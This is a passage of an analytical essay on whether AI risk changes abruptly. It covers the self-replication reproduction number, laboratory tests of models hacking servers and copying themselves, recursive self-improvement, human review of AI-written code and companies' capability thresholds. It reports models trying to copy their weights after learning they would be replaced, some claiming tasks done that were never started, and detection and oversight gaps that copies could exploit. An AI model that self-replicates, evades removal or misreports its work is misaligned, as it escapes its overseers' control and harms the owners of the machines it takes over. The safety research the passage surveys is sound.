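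But Claude Code also has a mode that skips both the prompts and the automated check, and by Anthropic's count a quarter of interactive sessions started in it. All five errors would get through in that mode, about nine times as many as in auto mode. A scale based on the user's role would place both modes at or near its top level, because a person doesn't routinely approve the agent's actions in either one.

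## Is self-replication a tipping point?

When an agent goes wrong, somebody can usually switch it off, even if they take weeks to notice. That is harder if the agent can self-replicate, which means setting up a working copy of itself on another machine without human help. People would then have to find and remove every copy.

Self-replication becomes a tipping point only when each copy of an AI model produces more than one further copy, on average, before someone removes it. In several recent experiments, AI models have copied themselves between poorly protected machines, but nobody has shown that they could copy themselves faster than they are removed on the open internet.

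### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. It corresponds to the 0.9 and 1.1 in the chain-letter example, but the actual number varies by chance from copy to copy. Suppose each copy makes new ones at random moments, at a steady average rate, until someone removes it after a fixed time. The number it makes then follows a Poisson distribution. With R = 1.1, about a third of copies make none, 37% make one and the rest make two or more.

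If R is below 1, the first copy makes R more copies on average, those copies make R² more on average, and so on. The average total, including the first copy, is 1 + R + R² + … = 1/(1 − R).

If R is above 1, the line of copies may never die out. Call the chance of this s. A line survives only if at least one of the new copies starts a surviving line of its own. The number of new copies that do so also follows a Poisson distribution, with an average of R × s, so the chance that none does is e^(−Rs). Therefore

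s = 1 − e^(−Rs)

Solving this for different values of R gives the last column below.

| R | Average total number of copies | Chance that the line never dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0 |
| 1.01 | No limit | 2% |
| 1.1 | No limit | 18% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 58% |
| 2 | No limit | 80% |

The chance of survival rises continuously from zero as R passes 1, so it does not jump there, but the kind of outcome changes. Every outbreak ends by itself when R is below 1, whereas some outbreaks with R above 1 end only when the copies run out of targets or somebody changes the conditions.

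The rise in harm can still be very steep. Suppose there are a million vulnerable machines, and cleaned machines can't be reinfected. A single copy leads to 10 infected machines on average if R = 0.9, and about 31,000 if R = 1.1. At R = 1.1, the copies usually die out after reaching a few machines, but in 18% of cases they spread to around 176,000.

This also makes failed outbreaks weak evidence of safety. If R is 1.1 and three copies escape on separate occasions, there is a 56% chance that all three lines die out. An observer might then reasonably but wrongly conclude that such copies can't spread.

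In practice, the number of new copies each copy makes would probably vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, with a few copies on well-connected machines making most of the new ones. For any given R, this variation makes the copies more likely to die out early, but the tipping point stays at R = 1.

### Why no autonomy level fixes R

R depends on the targets and the defenders as much as on the model. Suppose a copy tries one new machine a day and 10% of its attempts succeed.

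| Situation | Attempts that work | Days before removal | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10% | 9 | 0.9 |
| Defenders take two days longer | 10% | 11 | 1.1 |
| The model improves | 15% | 9 | 1.35 |
| The model improves, but owners secure half the machines | 7.5% | 9 | 0.68 |

The agent acts without anyone's approval in every row, so it stays at Level 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale of user roles. Their example of an unsupervised agent whose only tool is a calculator could also be at Level 5, although its R is 0. Level 5 therefore includes agents on both sides of the tipping point. A ranking by capability would be slightly better because it could reflect the improved model in the third row, but it wouldn't distinguish the first two rows, which differ only in the speed of the clean-up.

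### Tests of the separate skills

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has separately tested the skills that replication requires. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) divides replication into four jobs: getting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), obtaining money or computers, installing the model on new machines, and keeping it running there. Its 20 families of tasks cover these jobs, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

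The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the researchers used the hardest versions. This is a low standard, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent tries would meet it. Ten tries may be a fair allowance when failure has no consequences, but a real agent could be caught on its second try.

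AISI's *RepliBench*, an article about the same work, explains that a model that fails at a necessary job probably can't replicate, but that success at every job separately doesn't show that it can do them all in sequence. Every model tested failed a simulated bank-style identity check. But some failures may have understated what the models could do, because a few models noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to go on, and others reported finishing tasks that they had never started.

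Scores have risen quickly on the 11 of the 20 task families tracked in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at obtaining money and computers than at installing copies and keeping access to them, and AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. These weaknesses matter a great deal for R, because a copy that soon loses its machine has little time to make another.

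### Tests of the whole job

Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in China, tested whether models could make running copies of themselves. Two openly available models succeeded in 50% and 90% of trials, according to the blog post *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*. In a later study by the same group, a model less than half as large succeeded in 70%. The models already had access to the machine they were copying to, so these trials did not test whether they could break into one, which they would usually have to do first.

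Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, added the break-in. They work at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI abilities. They gave an agent a single instruction to get into a server that they had deliberately made vulnerable and to set up a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The table shows the results for three successive Claude Opus models, leaving out runs in which the model refused. (The last column is explained below.)

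| Model | Release | Took control of the server | Set up a working copy | Success per step, if all eight steps were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 6% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 16% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 81% | 97% |

Strictly speaking, this was not self-replication. Claude had no access to its own weights, so it installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model, which anyone can download. Any further spread would have depended on Qwen's ability to copy itself, and it succeeded in only 19% of the runs in which it tried. A smaller, newer Qwen model succeeded in 33%.

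The smaller model also completed a chain. The researchers started it on a machine in Canada, and it copied itself to the United States, then Finland, then India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, before they stopped the test. This shows that a copy can make a working copy of its own. It doesn't give a value for R, because the researchers supplied exactly one target for each copy.

At a 33% success rate, R would exceed 1 only if a copy tried more than three such targets before it was removed. That might take only an afternoon, since Air and colleagues put each replication at 30 to 60 minutes. But their agents knew the target's name in advance. On the internet, they would have to find servers that were both vulnerable and powerful enough to run the model, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle.

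### Was the rise to 81% sudden?

Claude's success rate rose fivefold, from 16% to 81%, in the three months between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The researchers tracked eight milestones, from finding the server to getting an answer from the new copy, so the p⁸ formula from the earlier eight-step example roughly estimates how much each step improved. Overall success rates of 6%, 16% and 81% correspond to per-step success rates (p) of about 0.70, 0.80 and 0.97. From Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, p would have risen by only about a fifth.

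This is only an illustration, because the steps were neither independent nor equally hard. Nearly all the failures came in the last three steps. Opus 4 got the weights onto the server in only 8 of the 35 runs that reached that step. Opus 4.5 did so in 32 of 37 and started the copied model in 26, but only 6 of those copies answered, compared with 29 of 34 for Opus 4.6. If Opus 4.5 had matched Opus 4.6 on that last step, its overall success rate would have been 60% instead of 16%.

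So one bottleneck explains much of the rise. Measuring only the break-ins would not have shown the rise, because all three models took control of the server almost every time. Each model had only 36 or 37 runs, so the difference between 6% and 16% could easily be chance, but the rise to 81% is too large for that.

### Spread through a network

Air and colleagues gave each copy one target at a time. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (a worm is a program that spreads by copying itself from one computer to another), Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) released an agent into a network of 33 simulated company machines and left it alone for seven days. They did this 15 times, using an unmodified open-weight model small enough to run on one graphics processor. The agent spread to 20.4 machines on average. In two runs it reached a seventh generation, counting each round of copies made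 by earlier copies as one generation.

Individual attempts to take control of a machine worked only 44% of the time. The worm got much further than one might expect from that rate because other copies could try again. If attempts were independent, three would have an 82% chance of at least one success.

The conditions favored replication, since every machine had at least one planted weakness and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Nobody removed copies either, so there is no measured removal time from which to calculate R.

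The final count doesn't give R either. The starting agent and its 20.4 copies make 21.4 agents, so each made 0.95 copies on average. Any outbreak that has stopped gives an average just below 1, however fast it spread at first, because every agent except the first was copied from exactly one other. The number of infected machines rose by a roughly constant amount each day and then levelled off. Growth should speed up if R is above 1 and targets are plentiful, but a network of 33 machines is too small to show whether that would have happened.

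In the main runs, the worm copied only the agent's program, and all the copies sent their requests to a shared pool of model servers. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the agent also installed the model in 68.8% of 32 attempts. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the risks of agents that spread, draws a similar distinction between copying an agent's personality and copying a model's weights. A personality is much easier to move because it can consist of a few text files, but whoever runs the model behind it can cut it off, which they couldn't do to a copy that carries its own model.

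### Spread across household devices

Large models need expensive hardware, which limits the machines they could spread to. Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, examined whether small models could run on much cheaper hardware. They split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. The model ran, but very slowly. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, gives the speed as 0.39 tokens (word fragments) per second, at which a 1,000-token plan would take 43 minutes to write.

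In a second test, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 spread to all eight simulated Android devices in four of five trials. GLM-5.2 is much larger than the models that might fit on household devices. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their past rate.

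They estimated that such a worm would double in number every few days. If it doubled every three days, one copy would become about 1,000 in a month and about a million in two months. That is slow for a worm and would give defenders time to notice it. But they would have no central place to shut it down, and many owners never check what software their televisions are running.

One of their results suggests that R might not stay fixed. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when small models left notes for later copies, success at setting up the model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Suppose R rose in the same proportion. A line that began with R = 0.7 would usually die out quickly, but if it lasted long enough for the notes to help, R could reach 1.3. Someone who measured only the first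 generation would miss that the line could later pass the tipping point.

Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers had removed some security steps from the spread test. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, pointed out that the devices required no password and called the experiment "engineered to succeed". Zhou and Freeman treat the results as an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator".

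Kurtzer's criticism is fair and largely applies to the other experiments too. Weak targets raise the measured success rate, so none of these figures is a reliable estimate of R outside the laboratory. But the experiments do show that today's models have the technical skill to copy themselves, at least when the targets are weak.

### Would a model copy itself without being told to?

Kurtzer also objected that the researchers had explicitly told the programs to spread. Air and colleagues gave the same kind of instruction in their tests. These experiments therefore measured only whether the programs could replicate, not whether they would do so without being told.

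Some models have tried to copy themselves in situations that researchers set up to provoke the behaviour. Air and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and colleagues (2025) in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure at work and had access to a suitable group of computers. In a study by Meinke and colleagues (2024), models sometimes tried to copy their weights elsewhere after learning that they were going to be replaced. But AISI reported no spontaneous attempts in its own evaluations, even as the models' replication skills improved.

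Models may also refuse to replicate when told to. In the first stage of the Palisade tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 62% of runs. If refusals count as failures, its success rate falls from 19% to 7%. Refusal lowers R, as a good defence does. If half of all copies refused to replicate, an R of 1.5 would fall to 0.75, and the line would die out.

That protection depends on who starts the outbreak. AISI warns that people can cheaply remove an open-weight model's trained refusals, so a criminal who wanted a worm could use a model that would otherwise refuse to help. A model's inclination to replicate matters much more if the concern is an agent escaping without instructions. The evidence above gives more reason to expect a deliberate release first, because models that anyone can download already have the ability, while uninstructed attempts have occurred only in special circumstances.

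### Ordinary worms already spread

Software without AI has passed this tipping point before. The WannaCry worm reached hundreds of thousands of computers within days in 2017 and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. NotPetya caused more than $10 billion of damage later that year. People eventually contained both, so an R above 1 is not necessarily catastrophic.

In some ways, AI worms would be worse at spreading than ordinary worms. An ordinary worm is a small file that can run on almost any vulnerable computer. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes and needs two powerful graphics processors, which few servers on the internet have.

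Self-replicating AI agents can adapt. An older worm carries a fixed list of weaknesses to exploit, so owners who repair those weaknesses are safe from it. Guan and colleagues' tests included three machines whose weaknesses became public only after the model's training ended. The agent could look up published information about these weaknesses, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Repairing one weakness would block one route into a machine, but the agent could look for another.

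This makes it harder, but not impossible, for defenders to lower R. If R is 2 and owners secure half of the vulnerable machines against every route, R falls to 1. If R is 1.1, securing about 9% is enough. Removing copies faster works just as well, because a copy that lasts half as long makes half as many others. Defenders can therefore push an outbreak back below the tipping point, and people who expect R to stay at its first-day value will overestimate the danger.

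It is less clear whether defenders could respond quickly enough. Air and colleagues list signs that could give a copy away, such as very large file transfers and unusual use of graphics processors, but those are routine at companies that work with AI. They also cite a median of 10 days for organisations to detect a break-in. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time, so R would exceed 1 even if only one attempt in 200 worked. At present, a shortage of suitable targets seems to protect better than the speed of detection, but that shortage is likely to ease as smaller models improve and more machines can run them.

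### What has to follow copying

Many copies of an AI agent would not by themselves be a catastrophe. In 2024, METR described a danger called rogue replication, in which AI agents copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Besides copying itself, a rogue agent would need somewhere to run, a way to stay there and the skill to do serious damage. AI companies once gave replication a prominent place in their safety policies, but Anthropic and OpenAI no longer use it to trigger safeguards.

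An agent can steal computers or rent them. Renting creates another tipping point, which comes when a copy earns more than its computer costs. The processor that the smaller Qwen model needs rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or $24 to $48 a day. A copy that earns $20 a day can't cover that, but one that reliably earns $100 a day can pay for itself and at least one more copy, as long as nobody closes its accounts. In AISI's 2025 tests, models persuaded some simulated people to give them money, but the identity check would have kept them out of ordinary banking.

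To stay on the machines it spreads to, an agent must evade people who are looking for it. Guan and colleagues' runs lasted a week with no defenders, and their worm did not try to hide. An agent that becomes a serious threat would probably face governments and technology companies, which can disconnect networks, seize servers and repair weaknesses across millions of machines. It would have to survive this for months, perhaps with less computing power each week.

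The damage also depends on what each copy can do. AISI's examples range from a persistent spam bot to costly cyberattacks. Saxton ran a one-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls the lights at home, and it tried to switch on a garage light that didn't exist. A million copies of that model would be a nuisance to clean up but could hardly plan an attack on a power grid. A few hundred copies of a much more capable model might be far more dangerous, even with an R below 1.

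Skill isn't always necessary, however. WannaCry couldn't reason at all, and it disrupted hospitals because the machines it locked happened to be theirs.

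## Does automating the last human step in AI research change the risk abruptly?

How much harm an AI agent could do depends partly on how capable it is, and AI systems now do much of the research that makes their successors more capable. Automating the last human step in that research probably wouldn't speed it up suddenly. That step limits how fast research can ever go, but the limit matters little until AI is very fast. If research no longer needed people at all, it could become much faster than any human team could make it. Its pace would then depend on computing power and on how quickly new improvements become harder to find.

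### Why 99% differs from 100%

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days. If AI makes 90 days of that work instant, the other 10 days still need people, so the project finishes 10 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, a project speeds up by a factor of 1/(1 − f) if a share f of the work becomes instant and the rest takes as long as before. Automating 99% of the work therefore speeds the project up by at most 100 times, and at 100% people no longer limit its speed.

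In practice AI's share of the work takes some time too. The table shows how much faster the whole project gets.

| AI's speed on its share, compared with people | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 times | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 times | 91 times | 1,000 times |
| Instant | 10 times | 100 times | No human limit |

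When AI works 10 times as fast as people, a fully automated laboratory is only slightly faster than one that is 99% automated. The gap becomes large only once AI is much faster than that. So automating the last 1% makes a difference in kind, but the difference might not show for some time.

Large accelerations can also come before the last human step is automated. A laboratory that is 99% automated could still work 50 times as fast as one staffed only by humans. METR (2026) criticised an Anthropic risk report for overlooking the possibility of a substantial acceleration before full automation.

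The formula assumes that the human part of the work stays the same size, but that part can grow. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how human code review became a bottleneck as the company's staff and AI agents produced more code.

### Experiments take time too

Even without people, AI systems doing research have to wait for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes 100 days, 30 of which are spent training test models and can't be shortened. If AI makes 99% of the other 70 days' work instant, the project takes 30.7 days; if it makes all of that work instant, the project takes 30. Automating the last human step makes the project about 2% faster in this example.

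Whether automating the last human step matters depends on how far extra thinking can replace experiments. Automated researchers might design smaller experiments or abandon hopeless ones sooner. Whitfill and Wu (2025) studied this question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data from four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

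Companies use a lot of computing power for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs 10%. Running AI researchers also takes computing power. According to *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), the heaviest 10% of AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their coding-agent use from about $1,000 to over $7,000 a day during the summer of 2026.

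### When does progress feed on itself?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design even better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. Cunningham and colleagues point out that it might not, because each improvement could be harder to find than the last.

The economists Aghion, Jones and Jones worked out in 2017 when automation could make economic growth accelerate, and later researchers adapted their approach to AI. Software is more efficient when it needs less computing power to reach a given level of ability. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort.

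In the simplest model, AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware. Each time software efficiency doubles, the same hardware can do twice as much research per month. But total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to produce the next doubling. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the later ones take this many months:

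| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 7.1 | 12 | 29 | 148 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 60 |
| 1.25 | 5.2 | 3.4 | 1.7 | 35 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20 |

Progress slows if r is below 1 and accelerates if it is above 1, so r = 1 is a tipping point, much as R = 1 is for self-replication. Early measurements may again give little warning. With r at 0.8 or 1.25, the second doubling differs by less than two months. (If r stayed at 2, the model would give an infinite number of doublings within 21 months. That can't happen, so r must eventually fall.)

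Nobody knows r precisely. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They also cite estimates of software progress ranging from 2.5 times a year, for the initial training of the largest models, to 10 times a year, for the whole process. If effort tripled each year, r would be about 0.8 under the lowest estimate and 2.1 under the highest, which are on opposite sides of the tipping point.

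AI can also speed up its own development while people still do some of the work. Cunningham and colleagues measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reported gains from coding agents suggest about 9% so far, though the figure has been rising. They also cite earlier studies, including one by Eth and Davidson (2025) for the research group Forethought, which found that past software progress would not have accelerated without such a feedback loop.

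The 15% figure depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1, about 7% would be enough, and today's 9% would already exceed that. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used by internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months, so research effort may have more than tripled in the past year, which would make r lower.

To combine these two conditions with the bottleneck formula, suppose r is 1.25 and AI gets faster in step with software efficiency. In a laboratory that is 99% automated, progress accelerates until research is about 20 times as fast as before. After that, the human 1% takes up so much of the remaining time that further improvements in AI don't speed research up enough to sustain the acceleration. In a fully automated laboratory, the acceleration continues until computing power runs short or r falls. The last human step can therefore determine whether an acceleration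 ends, even if it has little effect on when it begins.

### How much AI research is automated already?

As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

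Anthropic has since published a broader measure. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. It uses another scale, designed by the research group Epoch AI, that runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works without human intervention. ITHome's *Anthropic: Claude Already Leads 26% of Internal AI R&D Work* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude led about 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February, and at least collaborated on more than 90%, but that none of the work was fully autonomous.

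Anthropic based the index on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. The results are less reliable than an outside assessment because the two models may have the same blind spots.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying the pace of progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a central estimate of 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025, on tasks with clear goals. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of this.

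### Why the share of code says little

With an input of 80%, the bottleneck formula gives a fivefold speedup in research. METR's estimates imply that AI had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.8, which the formula gives when 44% of the work becomes instant. The comparison is rough because progress also depends on computing power, but it shows how far apart the two measures can be.

One reason is that people use AI to produce code they would never have written themselves. Suppose an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week, and Claude adds 4,000 lines of useful but optional tools. Claude writes 80% of the code, but the engineer still has as much to write as before. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, similarly objects to measuring the "fraction of work done by AIs", because a company with AI does different work.

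The code that people still write may also matter less than their decisions about what to build or test. Anthropic examined 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, and asked models to suggest a next step from the same point. Another Claude model, given the outcome of the session, rated the best model's suggestion above the human's 64% of the time. But at 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, it rated the models' suggestions higher only about 20% of the time. This suggests that AI can often improve on researchers' poor decisions but seldom on their good ones.

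The same problem affects any average taken over a ladder of tasks. If 99 of 100 equally long tasks are fully automated and the last still needs a person throughout, average automation is 99%, but the remaining task limits the overall speed-up to 100 times.

### The case for gradual change

In a November 2026 debate, Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubted that AI could keep accelerating research for long on a fixed stock of computers and data. The feedback would have to continue through many tenfold improvements before it stopped, and Erdil thought there was too little evidence that it would. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gives this a 10–20% chance over the next three years, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Both accept that the feedback could happen, and they disagree mainly about how far it can go.

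Erdil's doubts fit the history of other fields. Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors has required ever more research effort. They also expect growth spurts, in which AI quickly improves one part of the process until little room for improvement is left. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's potential can become at most twice as efficient. If two parts of training cost the same and AI makes one of them free, the total cost falls by half and no further.

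AI could also become much better at AI research without improving as much at other work. The danger might then come mainly from skills such as hacking, where a computer can easily check whether an attempt worked.

None of this rules out a long acceleration. Two of the paper's authors write in a note for METR (2026) that they don't find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming.

### The case for abrupt change

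Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who hosted the debate, expected slower progress until November 2026. Patel's main argument comes from mathematics. In 2023 a leading model couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and by autumn 2026 AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours, without showing that it could ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this limitation matters even less in AI research, where companies mostly want methods that measurably work rather than theory for its own sake.

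One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the job, because a model can learn to score well without becoming more useful. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answers that some good measures already exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Another objection is that progress depends on better data, which AI can't simply invent. A study that Patel helped fund found that data explained more of the progress in initial training since 2019 than new model designs did. But most of the improvement came from better filtering and artificial data, which AI researchers produce without help from experts in other fields.

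These are good reasons to expect AI to take over most of the human work, but weaker evidence about what happens afterwards. A computer can check a finished proof quickly, but a new training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works at full scale. So we can't infer from fast progress in mathematics how much experiments will slow AI research, or whether r is above 1.

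### What would tell them apart?

If Erdil is right, the benefit from each new model should shrink as automation spreads. Code would pile up awaiting review, experiments would wait for machines, and progress would slow whenever growth in computing power slowed. If Patel is right, each doubling of software efficiency should take less time than the last, even on the same hardware, and models should also improve at work that is hard to score. Patel expects one year to bring as much progress as the roughly six years between GPT-3 and GPT-6.

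The evidence so far slightly favours acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain Anthropic's faster progress, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration within a year. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has already passed the threshold in its safety policy, which is a doubling of pace. But one doubling doesn't show that another will follow. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a model to show that progress can be fast without feeding on itself, and can start to feed on itself before anyone sees an acceleration.

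Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easy test. Companies could ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If extra researchers alone would help almost as much as both together, automation could speed up research a great deal. If extra researchers would help very little, computing power is the limit, and automating the last human step matters less.

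### When the last human step is a check

Speed is only part of the risk, because the last human step may be the one where somebody checks the work. As AI gets faster, skipping that check saves a larger share of a project's time, which gives companies more reason to skip it. Suppose people spend one day reviewing a project and AI does everything else. Skipping the review shortens the project by 9% if AI takes ten days, and by half if AI takes one day.

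People already see only a small part of what Anthropic's agents do. ITHome reports that the company's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of them reach a human reviewer. Anthropic found that automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past claude.ai failures, which human reviewers had missed. But the test didn't measure how many of the bugs that people do catch would get past the automated reviewer.

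A missed flaw could also do more damage here than in an ordinary software project. Anthropic warns that rare misaligned behaviour in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors. A company could end human review with a single decision, even if AI's research skills had improved smoothly. As with the coding agent, how much the risk then rises depends on how many flaws the reviewers were catching.

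## Do AI companies' capability thresholds mark sharp changes?

Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies mark the points at which a company has to act. There is little evidence that risk changes sharply at exactly those points, although OpenAI intends its highest level to mark a new kind of danger. Unlike most autonomy levels, each threshold is tied to a stated danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, and to safeguards the company says it will have in place. A badly placed threshold can therefore do real damage, and tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed it.

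### How a threshold works

To set a threshold, a company describes how an AI model could cause severe harm, then names an ability that would make such harm more likely. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. A model reaches OpenAI's lower threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered.

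Next, OpenAI tests for the ability. It uses a version of the model that rarely refuses, because an attacker would try to get past refusals, and gives it the best available tools. Automated tests come first. If their results are worrying or unclear, an internal group of senior staff can ask for slower checks, such as laboratory studies. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold and recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership decides. OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people may later find better ways to use it.

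Because companies test only at intervals, they also need a safety margin. Anthropic's first policy called for a test whenever effective compute (training compute, adjusted for more efficient methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give warning while the dangerous ability was still a sixfold increase away. Suppose a model trained with 1 unit of effective compute shows no warning signs. The dangerous ability should then need at least 6 units, and the next test comes at 4. But if the ability appears abruptly at 3 units, the company will have a dangerous model before it runs the next test.

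In a 2024 review, included in its history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that it couldn't predict this margin with confidence. In one area it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It judged the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly as models grew, but said it might need proper predictions later. So the margin protects against a moderately steep rise in ability but offers little protection against a jump.

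Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels and sets them separately for areas such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. It also sets alert thresholds, which a model should reach some time before the critical level. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. An alert gives a company time to prepare only if models then take a while to reach the critical level.

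### Anthropic's safety levels

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company modeled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program, and ASL-2 covered the chatbots of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of acting autonomously. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. It said it would pause development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

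| Version | Change most relevant to thresholds |
|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Links each safety level to dangerous abilities and required safeguards |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Replaces the replication trigger with a checkpoint |
| 2.1, March 2025 | Splits the threshold for automated AI research into two |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the pause commitment and the rising series of safety levels |
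| 3.1, April 2026 | Clarifies that the AI research threshold means a doubled pace of AI progress, not doubled productivity |
| 3.3, May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. It could no longer rule out that the model was dangerous enough to require the new safeguards, though it had not established that it was. The safeguards included software that blocks dangerous biological and chemical content in users' requests and the model's answers. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of the policy, it counted this as a success because the policy had pushed the company to build better protection.

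Anthropic was less happy with the thresholds themselves. It had hoped that a model crossing one would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it found the thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", and uncertain results made a weak case for others to act. One company also could not meet the highest levels alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that security good enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible".

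Version 3.0 therefore separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the ASL-3 protections and adds a public list of nonbinding safety goals. It also adds a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses overall risk, not just model capabilities.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. But they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy let it lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them. They also say the old policy gave Anthropic a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because crossing one would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause. On balance, they prefer an honest,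 weaker commitment to one that a company wouldn't keep.

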